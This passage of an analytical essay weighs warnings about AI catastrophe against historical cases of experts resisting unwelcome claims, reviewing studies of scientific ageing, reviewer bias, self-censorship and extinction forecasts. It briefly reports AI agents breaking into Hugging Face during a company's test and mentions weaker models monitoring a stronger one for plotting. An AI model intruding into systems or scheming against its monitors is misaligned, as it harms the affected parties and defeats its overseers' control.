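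Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI, but he takes the dangers of AI seriously. He signed the same open letter as Bengio in 2023 and has argued that unreliable AI can do serious harm without being superintelligent.

Another objection is to how people repeated the warnings. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) says catastrophic risk is worth investigating but objects to presenting extinction within four years as established science. A warning can easily change when it is repeated. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), for example, changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cut the period by more than half.

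Davila Montenegro also points out that a forecast of extinction combines several claims. Someone must build and deploy a dangerous system, the safeguards must fail, and the result must kill everyone. Multiplying guesses for each step can mislead, because the steps may be linked. If three steps each have a 50 per cent chance and are independent, all three happen 12.5 per cent of the time. If the first step makes the others almost certain, the figure is close to 50 per cent. Two researchers could therefore agree on the probability of each step but differ by a factor of about four on the probability of extinction.

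### A survey taken after the incidents

The AI Impacts results appeared in September 2026, during this argument, and journalists cited them as evidence that concern extended well beyond a few insiders. The results support that claim, but researchers had answered the questions in December 2024, so the results cannot show how the field reacted to the events of 2026.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent not at all plausible. Most thought the main dangers would come from how people used AI, much as respondents to the University College London survey had.

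In one poll, nearly 40 per cent of respondents wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half wanted companies to slow down or stop. In an earlier survey, four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). The later figure may reflect a real change, but the wording was different, and someone can oppose maximum speed without wanting to slow down. With only 103 respondents, even a random sample could be wrong by nearly 10 percentage points either way.

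Almost half of the Cybernews respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Nearly two-thirds thought a major risk within five years was at least somewhat plausible, so at least one in ten must have held both views.

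## What large studies of scientists show about resistance

Surveys of AI researchers record opinions on a question that nobody can yet settle. In older sciences, researchers have tracked how hundreds of scientists reacted to a new theory, or how reviewers judged thousands of papers. Most of these studies measure how scientists respond to new ideas, and far fewer measure how they respond to claims they would lose something by accepting. These two kinds of response can have different causes.

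### Age and the acceptance of new theories

Planck's principle says that new theories win because their opponents die, but the early dispute he based it on is a poor example. The dispute was over his own work on the second law of thermodynamics, and the sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988 that other physicists seem to have accepted Planck's view in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win the argument for Planck, was fourteen years older.

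In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle by studying when British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. They dated each scientist's acceptance from written opinions. Among those who had accepted evolution by 1869, the older scientists had done so as quickly as the younger ones. But the few who still rejected it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, gives the number of scientists as 78 and slightly overstates the result by reporting that age had no influence.

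Messeri studied how scientists came to accept plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large moving plates. He read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find when each one accepted that continents move. Those who had accepted it by 1963 had been working 19 years longer, on average, than those who had not. The gap was 23 years for those who accepted it in 1964. It shrank and eventually reversed only when new evidence from the sea floor and from earthquakes persuaded many geologists in 1966 and 1967.

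Messeri's explanation was that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, and senior scientists can take that risk more safely. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears and younger scientists adopt it faster. He noted a similar pattern in the reception of Lavoisier's oxygen theory, whose first converts were middle-aged. His explanation involves the harm a claim can do as well as its novelty, although the harm is to the scientist who supports it.

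Both studies looked only at theories that won, so they cannot show whether young scientists are also quicker to accept theories that fail. Messeri's study also begins some fifty years after Alfred Wegener proposed that continents drift. Geologists attacked the idea fiercely in the 1920s, and most of those critics had probably retired or died by 1966. A defender of Planck could therefore argue that the idea won acceptance only after its early opponents were gone. But many of the geologists who converted in the late 1960s had themselves rejected moving continents until the new data arrived.

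In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin cite the study of evolution and two later tests by other researchers, and conclude that there is little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

### Age and everyday research

Age seems to matter more in ordinary research, where no great theory is at stake. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 to identify new ideas and the papers that built on them. Younger researchers were more likely to try out new ideas. Papers were most likely to build on new ideas when they had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine is usually the head of the laboratory. Working with an older colleague therefore does not seem to hold a young researcher back.

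In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans studied all fields using a database of 241 million articles. For their main results, they followed about 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. The works a scholar cited were on average eight years old at the start of a career and twelve years old after forty years. Fields with more older scientists also took up new topics more slowly.

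Someone who has read a literature for forty years knows more of the old papers worth citing, so a preference for older work need not be resistance. Cui and colleagues make the stronger claim that older scientists actively defend against new ideas. They used a language-processing program to classify 236 million citations and found that critical ones came disproportionately from scientists older than those they criticised. The share of papers containing at least one critical citation also rose by about 15 per cent over a thirty-year career.

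The program counted as critical any citation that contrasted or compared two pieces of work. A scientist who writes "our estimate is higher than theirs" is not necessarily resisting anything. Even real criticism may be correct, and the program could not detect when it was. The study is also correlational, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, so it shows that scientists' attention changes as they age but not that age causes them to reject good ideas.

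### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

Planck's remark also suggests that powerful scientists hold their fields back until they die. To test this, Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

To define a scientist's field, the researchers took each paper from the last five years of a star's life that listed the star as last author, and used the PubMed database to find articles with similar words and subject headings. They counted each such group of articles as one small subfield. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields.

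A subfield may grow or shrink for many reasons besides a star's death, so the researchers needed a comparison. For each paper by a star who had died, they looked in the same journal and year for papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They kept those that had a similar number of authors and citations and whose living star was within five years of the dead star's age. For example, they matched a 1998 *Science* paper on yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, with one on hepatitis C from the same journal and year. The matching produced 31,142 comparison subfields.

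They then compared the change after a death with the change in the matched subfields over the same years. Suppose that outsiders publish 10 papers a year in each of two similar subfields. After a star in one subfield dies, outsiders publish 8.7 papers a year in that subfield and 8 in the other. The estimated effect of the death is an increase of about 9 per cent, even though outsiders published fewer papers in both subfields. The raw averages showed a similar pattern, with activity declining in both groups but outsiders' papers declining more slowly after a death.

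| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death, relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| All papers except the star's own | +5.2% (could be chance) |
| By the star's past co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, least-cited quarter of papers | −3% (could be chance) |
| By everyone else, most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |

The 8.6 per cent rise also appeared in the 2015 working paper. Its margin of error runs from about 3 to 15 per cent, so the effect is real but could be small. The rise came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere. Their papers did not usually overturn what the field believed.

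Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been blocking outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals. Papers by non-collaborators also rose more after the deaths of more eminent stars, by about 13 per cent for those with above-median citations and about 4 per cent for the others. The researchers concluded that outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field.

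This is a reasonable inference, but nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away. The stars could also have blocked papers as anonymous referees, which the data on editors and grant panels would not show. Some gatekeeping may also have continued through the stars' collaborators. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 per cent where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, but did not detectably rise where more of them had.

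The results fit only part of what Planck wrote. Azoulay and colleagues measured who published in a subfield but not what those scientists believed, so their study cannot show whether opponents of a theory changed their minds. Most of the effect also came from star scientists who died relatively young. If ageing scientists were the main obstacle, the deaths of the oldest stars should have mattered most, but their effect was small and uncertain.

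The study also does not show that science would be better off without its stars. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) wrote in the working paper that stars "hold on to their exalted position a bit too long", but in the published version they called the implications for society ambiguous, because a leading scientist can also give a young field shared methods and a direction.

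These findings concern novelty and eminence. The newcomers' ideas were new, but nothing suggests that the star or the star's colleagues would have lost money or felt guilty if they had accepted them.

### Reviewers and results they dislike

Scientists who review papers for journals can delay a claim more directly. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested whether reviewers judge a study by its methods or by its conclusion. He sent versions of one manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviour analysis. It described an experiment on whether rewarding people for an activity makes them less interested in it for its own sake. Behaviourists used rewards widely in schools and clinics, so they had a practice to defend as well as a theory.

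The methods section was identical in every version, but the results differed. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the results supported the behaviourist view and 2.4 when they contradicted it. Mahoney had also accidentally introduced a small inconsistency into the manuscript. About 71 per cent of the reviewers who read the unwelcome result noticed it, compared with 25 per cent of those who read the welcome one.

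A reviewer can have good reason to distrust a surprising result. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of a theory and thinks that one study in five is badly flawed. A sound study finds the truth, while a flawed one is equally likely to support or contradict the theory. She should then put the chance that a study is flawed at 56 per cent if it contradicts the theory and 12 per cent if it supports it. She would be right to look harder for mistakes in a study that contradicts the theory. But if the theory is wrong, the same reasoning will lead her to dismiss the evidence that could correct her.

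Mahoney's experiment comes closest of these to testing how reviewers respond to unwelcome claims, but it is small and old. He had only about fifteen reviewers for each version, all from one journal, and he assumed they were committed behaviourists.

In 2010, Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues ran a larger experiment that repeated part of Mahoney's design without threatening a theory. They sent reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented antibiotic trial, and 210 replied. Of those whose version reported a difference between the treatments, 97 per cent recommended publication, compared with 80 per cent of those whose version reported none. The second group also found about twice as many of the errors the researchers had planted. Reviewers can therefore prefer one result to another even when neither threatens a theory they hold, which makes it harder to attribute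 all of Mahoney's effect to threatened commitments.

Reviewers also respond to who wrote a paper, as Barber's list would suggest. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues had more than 500 reviewers assess a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the junior author's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 23 per cent of those who saw only the laureate's and 48 per cent of those who saw no name. An unknown scientist with an unwelcome claim would face this disadvantage whether the claim was sound or false.

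### Whether editors and funders reject novelty

Experiments with invented papers cannot show how often journals reject good work. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts that researchers had submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted about 6 per cent, and 808 of the manuscripts were eventually published, there or elsewhere. The three journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

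That is less damning than it sounds, because journals that accept so few papers will miss many good ones. If the editors had picked 6 per cent of the manuscripts at random, they would have had about a 40 per cent chance of missing all 14. Across the whole set they did better than chance, because the papers they accepted generally received more citations than those they rejected. Some of that advantage may have come from appearing in a famous journal. Citations also measure attention, so a highly cited paper need not be correct. Most of the 14 papers only had to be sent to another journal to be published.

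Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) tested funders' attitudes to novelty more directly. At a leading American medical school, 142 researchers each scored 15 of 150 short research proposals, assigned at random, without knowing who had written them. They gave lower scores to more novel proposals, meaning those that combined subject headings nobody had combined before, and to proposals close to their own speciality. Boudreau's team thought the difficulty of judging unfamiliar ideas explained the pattern better than reviewers' private interests did. The team did not know which proposals would have succeeded, so they could not say whether the low scores were mistakes.

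Journal editors do not seem to share this dislike of novelty. In 2022 Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. They measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals cited in a manuscript were, and found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted. One possible reason for the difference is that a paper already contains results, whereas funding a proposal means paying for an idea that may fail.

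In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved from their previous work, using millions of papers and patents. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had, and this "pivot penalty" has grown over the past five decades. The newcomers may have done worse work because they lacked experience, or specialists may have ignored good work by outsiders. But the outsiders who entered a subfield after a star scientist's death did unusually well, which suggests that timing and the reception they expected both matter.

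### Claims that scientists consider harmful

We can learn little from the studies of novelty about claims that scientists reject because they seem dangerous or offensive. In 2023 the psychologist Cory Clark and many colleagues argued that scientists who censor one another often have *prosocial* motives, meaning that they want to protect other people. A reviewer might block a paper for fear that readers will use it against a vulnerable group. Others may want to protect themselves or a colleague from attack.

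Clark and her colleagues defined censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. This definition is hard to apply because reviewers who dislike a conclusion can nearly always find a fault in the methods, and may sincerely believe that the fault is their reason for objecting. The article reviewed earlier evidence and proposed further research, so it does not show how common such censorship is. A version of Mahoney's experiment could separate dislike of the conclusion from concern about quality by giving reviewers papers with identical methods but either a harmful or a harmless conclusion.

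In 2024 Clark and another group of colleagues published a survey of 470 psychology professors at American universities. They had first interviewed 41 professors to find out which conclusions psychologists considered taboo. The survey asked about ten of these conclusions, including that social science discriminates against conservatives and that gender bias is not the main reason science and engineering have fewer women than men.

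Almost all the professors worried about the social consequences of saying what they believed about these claims. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones, despite their strong protection against dismissal. But most respondents opposed punishing colleagues for conclusions that others find immoral, so some may have overestimated the hostility they would face.

Professors who were more confident that a taboo claim was true were more likely to keep quiet about it. This could make a field look more united than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 professors believe a claim and 60 reject it. If three-quarters of the believers keep quiet but only a quarter of the others do, 10 people will speak for the claim and 45 against it. An observer who counted only those who spoke would put support at 18 per cent, when it is actually 40 per cent.

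The survey measures silence, and people can keep quiet about false beliefs as easily as about true ones, so it is not evidence that psychologists are suppressing truths. For each of the ten claims, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others were completely certain that it was false. At least one group must be wrong each time, and the survey does not show which. Similarly, AI academics told interviewers that warning of catastrophe could make them look like crackpots, but this does not show that such warnings are correct.

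The respondents also chose to take part, and professors who feel silenced may have been more willing to answer. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as self-censorship, and some may have included ordinary tact or uncertainty.

Better evidence comes from asking scientists what they did after a particular threat. In 2003 a conservative religious group drew up a list of researchers with federal grants, many of whom studied sexual behaviour or drug use, and members of Congress questioned the value of such work. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the researchers and interviewed 30. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, a quarter had dropped whole topics from their research, and four had moved to safer fields or jobs.

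Critics had already singled out Kempner's respondents, so the figures do not describe scientists in general. But her study shows that self-censorship can change what researchers investigate, as well as what they say. This effect is hard to detect afterwards, because a study that was never carried out leaves no rejected manuscript.

Self-censorship may also have become more common. In a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 American academics by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which campaigns for free speech, 35 per cent said they had toned down something they wrote to avoid controversy. In a survey of social scientists in the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists, the figure was 9 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the later survey covered academics in every discipline and people may now be more willing to admit to self-censorship.

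Researchers know even less about how often institutions punish scientists for unwelcome claims. In *The Scientific Straightjacket*, Martin (1981) described ten cases from Australia and New Zealand in which academics and scientists working on environmental issues met obstruction or threats to their jobs. One warned people working with ethylene oxide, a sterilising chemical, about its hazards, and his institute dismissed him less than three months later. Martin thought there were many more such cases, but he had learned of most of the ten through personal contacts and acknowledged that there was little documentation of the problem's scale.

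He also cited a study of 217 contested dismissals that the American Association of University Professors had reported between 1916 and 1970. Only 13 involved any suggestion that the person was incompetent. This shows that universities often dismissed people for reasons other than incompetence, though not necessarily because of their research. The cases can't be used to calculate a rate of suppression, because they leave out everyone who resigned quietly or avoided the controversial subject.

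## What the cases share, and how far AI risk resembles them

The famous cases are too few, and too selectively remembered, to estimate how often experts resist well-founded but unwelcome claims. But comparing them can show which features sound and unsound claims share. We cannot use those features to judge whether the warnings about AI are right.

### The cases side by side

| Claim | Cost of acceptance to the experts | Who controlled the evidence | Mechanism known? | Decisive test possible? | Claimant's standing | Years to acceptance | What ended the delay |
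|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' hands spread childbed fever | Guilt over patients' deaths | Hospitals | No | Partly, since any hospital could try the washing | Junior doctor | 30–40 | Germ theory |
| Leaded petrol harms the public | Income and research funding | Mostly the industry | Partly | Only slowly | Leading authority (Hamilton), later an outsider (Patterson) | About 50 from 1925, or 10 from 1965 | Independent measurements, regulation, catalytic converters |
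| Bacteria cause most ulcers | Standing as experts on acid | Any hospital with endoscopes | Partly | Yes | Pathologist and trainee | 11 | Controlled trials |
| COVID-19 is airborne | Money for masks and ventilation, embarrassment | Agencies chose what to review | Yes | Only indirectly | Eminent in other fields | About 2 | Probably mounting evidence from outbreaks |
| Neutrons could start a chain reaction | Little in 1934, credit for discoveries in 1939 | Any laboratory with a neutron source | In outline | Yes, once fission was known | Refugee physicist | About 5 | Discovery of fission |
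| Ice sheets could raise the sea by metres this century | Funding and standing, in Hansen's view | Many research groups | Partly | Only by waiting | Leading climate scientist | Undecided | – |
| HIV does not cause AIDS | Guilt over treatment | Many research groups | No | Yes | Eminent virologist | Rejected | – |
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | Guilt, lost trust in vaccines | National health records | No | Yes | Hospital researcher | Rejected | – |
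| Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | Income, careers, a clear conscience | Mostly the frontier labs | Disputed | Perhaps not in advance | Anyone from outsiders to Turing Award winners | Undecided | – |

Semmelweis was right that doctors were harming their patients, but Duesberg and Wakefield made the same charge and were wrong, so being unwelcome doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. The claimant's standing is no guide either, since Marshall was right as a trainee and Duesberg was wrong despite his eminence.

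Having a known mechanism helps a claim gain acceptance less than one might expect. The lack of one hurt Semmelweis's case, but aerosol scientists could explain their claim with ordinary physics and still met resistance. In 1987 the correct view of AIDS also had no known mechanism.

Most specialists changed their minds within a few years of a good test. Childbed fever is an exception, because many hospitals outside Vienna did not try chlorine even though they could have done so cheaply. Lead took the longest, and it is the only case in which the people who stood to lose also controlled most of the research.

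AI looks most like leaded petrol in two respects. The frontier labs hold the newest models and most of the records of how they behave, and there may be no decisive test before any harm occurs. Both could prolong the dispute, whether the warnings are right or wrong.

### Russell's use of Rutherford and Szilard

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell tells how Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine, and how Szilard read about the dismissal and thought of the neutron chain reaction within a day. Russell concludes that we should not stake our future on human ingenuity failing.

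The story is a good reply to people who say that a technology is out of reach. The computer scientist Cal Newport recently made such a claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he says that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". He may be right about their present methods, as Rutherford was about the methods of 1933. But such claims can go out of date quickly. Physicists found the neutrons they needed about three months after the discovery of fission.

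The story does not show that AI will develop in the same way. Szilard had an idea within a day, but finding an element that would make it work took another five years. Other ideas that physicists dismissed, such as cold fusion, still don't work.

People who fear losing control of AI must argue both that a superhuman machine is possible and that its makers will fail to control it. Szilard's story supports only the first claim. Rutherford doubted that people could release the energy in atoms, but nobody in the 1930s had to argue that a bomb would choose its own targets.

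### Income, careers and the burden of proof

Another argument for the analogy is that AI researchers depend on AI for their income and careers, and may want to believe that their work is harmless. Bengio said this about himself.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If income were the main cause of disbelief, senior employees should be the least worried, because they have the most to lose. Marks's remark is one person's impression, and Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, but it suggests that money may influence what people at the labs do more than what they believe.

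People who warn about AI carry the burden of proof, as critics of leaded petrol did. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that this burden should be heavy for anyone who considers a radical transformation by AI inevitable. In 1983 Vernor Vinge wrote that the outcome was more certain than the technical route to it. Nick Bostrom made a more modest claim, which depended on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. A warning needs only a serious chance of disaster, so refuting Vinge's claim of inevitability does not refute the warning.

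The opposite of Kehoe's rule, banning something until it is proven harmless, would work no better for AI than for lead. Nobody can prove a future machine harmless, and banning it would deprive people of any benefits it might have brought.

### A claim that nobody has proved

Every correct claim in the table was unproven at first, so lack of proof does not distinguish AI risk from the other cases. But because AI risk is still unproven, anyone who calls Hinton a modern Semmelweis is assuming that Hinton is right.

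*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Kraus thinks they have not settled how hard it is to give such an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, or what people will do before superhuman AI exists.

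Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced but left people with a craving for ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up with a different goal. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He adds that cheap AI models could monitor a more powerful one for signs of plotting, and that alarming incidents might lead governments to act in time.

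Much depends on whether we can learn about stronger AI systems by testing weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, because a system that cannot kill everyone is in a different situation from one that can. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between the two, and without one, developers could fix problems one generation at a time. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the only decisive test might be fatal. Their claim would then be very hard to refute, which is a weakness in a scientific claim, but it could still be true.

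Kraus does not think the gaps in their argument vindicate the sceptics. He considers even a small chance of extinction arguably too high.

### Warnings from the top of the field

Semmelweis was an assistant, and Patterson was a geochemist among toxicologists. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the largest AI companies are far better placed to be heard. The analogy to AI risk was closer before 2023, because most of the well-known warnings then came from outside AI research.

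Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that sceptics are now the ones who struggle to be heard. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in news coverage of AI. It argues that journalists believe industry insiders too readily and either ignore critics or confine them to the "sceptics box". This is a fair complaint about journalism, but being ignored does not make sceptics right any more than it made Duesberg right. Prominent sceptics such as LeCun also have no trouble finding an audience.

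Eminent people can also accept a warning without acting on it. Several AI executives have endorsed the warning about AI risk but, apart from some pauses in 2026, have continued to build more powerful systems, which they blame on competition. If the labs are resisting the warning, they are doing so more in practice than in their stated beliefs. Carl Braun, by contrast, rejected Semmelweis's theory but kept up the chlorine washing.

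### Warnings as advertising

Lead companies insisted that their product was safe, but some AI companies say that theirs could kill everyone. Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that such warnings advertise the technology's power. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), a machine that could destroy humanity sounds worth an enormous investment, and talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. In a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, the investor Marc Andreessen instead accuses some chief executives of wanting regulations that would create a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and keep out new competitors.

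If so, the labs may partly welcome the claim, although they would gain much less from the conclusion that they should stop building their products.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks these accusations are "clearly false". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he points out that the latest AI Impacts survey found widespread concern among respondents, most of whom were academics with no company affiliation. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Chivers notes, for example, that Dario Amodei wrote a paper on AI safety with Paul Christiano in 2016, which was five years before Amodei co-founded Anthropic.

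This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the warning. It does not establish that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those at the labs, as Alexander also claims. In the 2025 interviews, academics were more doubtful about an intelligence explosion than lab researchers were. A company can also exploit a warning that its founders gave sincerely.

The motive behind the warning cannot show whether it is true, just as Wakefield's payments from lawyers could not show whether the MMR vaccine causes autism.

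### AI as "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is a "normal" technology like electricity. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they object to both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about their argument, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the development of useful products and their spread through society. A model can do well on tests long before anyone turns it into a useful product. Electric power took about forty years to make factories much more productive, partly because owners had to reorganise them around the new motors.

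If AI spreads at a similar pace, people should have time to notice failures and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent, according to an outline of their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that Stephens reproduces.

Their argument is stronger for harms that depend on widespread adoption, such as job losses, than for harms that begin inside a lab. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a company's own test, so no customer had to adopt anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people noticed the attack and stopped it, which is how normal technologies become safer. Kraus thinks it is still an open question whether people could stop a much more capable system.

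### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about numbers in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter. They think a forecaster can justify a probability in one of three ways:

- **From past cases.** Insurers have records of many car accidents, but nobody has a record of comparable AI catastrophes.
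- **From a reliable theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. AI has no equivalent theory.
- **From judgment.** A forecaster with a good record may deserve trust even without a full explanation, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median expert forecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 per cent.

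A good general forecasting record would not show which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Showing reliably that this forecaster is worse would take around a trillion forecasts using the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. That is partly because the two forecasters judge different events. If they judged the same events, it would still take roughly 100,000 forecasts, which is more than anyone makes.

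They also argue that governments must be able to explain costly restrictions to the public, and cannot do so with a guess. This is a good objection to basing a law on one person's figure of 10 per cent. But as a reader of the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. A government that does nothing is also judging that the risk is low enough to accept.

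One option, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, is to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Better security at biology laboratories, for example, would also protect people from human terrorists. This approach does not help decide whether to take drastic measures, such as a worldwide halt, which are worthwhile only if the danger is substantial.

Another option is to stop asking for a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends additional ways of expressing uncertainty, because experts have so little evidence on which to base a probability. An assessor could, for instance, give a range from 0.1 to 20 per cent and say what evidence would narrow it.

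### Suspecting both sides equally

Each side accuses the other of wishful or self-serving thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI will change the world, and that giving a high probability of doom has become a way for safety researchers to show commitment. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The reply's author admits to wanting this too.

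Both suspicions are plausible. A safety researcher's funding may depend on people taking the danger seriously, and an AI developer's income may depend on playing it down. Andreessen invests in AI companies that regulation could hurt. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and Narayanan and Kapoor have been writing one.

A fair test of a statement is to ask how likely the person would be to make it if it were false. If an executive looking for investors would warn of catastrophe 80 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 60 per cent of the time when it was not, then by Bayes' rule the warning should raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 10 per cent to only about 13 per cent. If a researcher would resign in protest 10 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 2 per cent of the time when it was not, the resignation should raise the estimate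 from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent.

The same test applies to reassurance. An AI investor who says there is nothing to fear provides little evidence. A safety researcher who becomes less worried, as Bengio did in 2026, provides more, though Bengio was partly judging his own project. The numbers for the resignation also assume that the researcher has good judgment, which Duesberg did not.

### Clarke and Eddy's method

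In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, proposed a way to recognise neglected warnings that deserve attention. They studied experts whom officials had ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They called these experts Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth who could foresee disasters but whom no one believed.

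Their "Cassandra Coefficient" has four components, and an analyst scores each one as high, medium, low or absent (The Washington Times, 2017). The components cover 24 factors. Garber (2017) stresses in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* that the scores depend on the analyst's judgment, not a formula.

Clarke and Eddy discussed AI in the book and in an article for the news site GeekWire. There Clarke and Eddy asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra, but gave no scores. One reasonable scoring of the warnings as they stand in 2026 would be:

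| Component | Some of the factors | Score for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | The disaster has never happened before and sounds outlandish | High |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible, and officials prefer half-measures | High |
| The person who warns | A proven expert who relies on data | Medium: great expertise, little direct data |
| The critics | They have a stake in rejecting the warning, or say that now is not the time | Medium: true of some critics but not others |

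These scores would put AI high on a list of warnings to investigate. But most of the factors help explain why people ignore a warning, and don't show whether it is true. Clarke told Big Think that the method can begin to show "who's right and who's Chicken Little", but false warnings also sound outlandish and predict things that have never happened. Duesberg's false claim would also score well, because he was a proven expert who challenged a consensus and his critics had professional reasons to reject it.

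Clarke and Eddy also built their method mainly from warnings that came true. A reader commenting on Clarke's article *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette pointed out that someone who predicted a severe slump in every major city would be right about a few of them without deserving credit.

The method does not reliably pick out even the warnings that the book praises, such as an accountant's warning that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applied the coefficient to that case and gave low scores to the warning and its critics, a moderate score to the decision-makers and a high score to the accountant. By those scores, the warning deserved only fairly low priority. The reviewer also found an error in the book's claim that nearly every relevant expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, when fewer than half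 did.

Clarke told MIT News that people with sound warnings show their data to other experts and challenge them to find a mistake. Checking for this is the most useful part of the method. It would have helped Patterson, whose measurements other chemists could repeat, and exposed Duesberg, whose claim failed when researchers compared patients with and without HIV. It helps less with AI because nobody has data on superhuman machines. Critics can find gaps in an argument about such machines, as Kraus did, but they have no measurements to repeat.

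### Remedies with some evidence behind them

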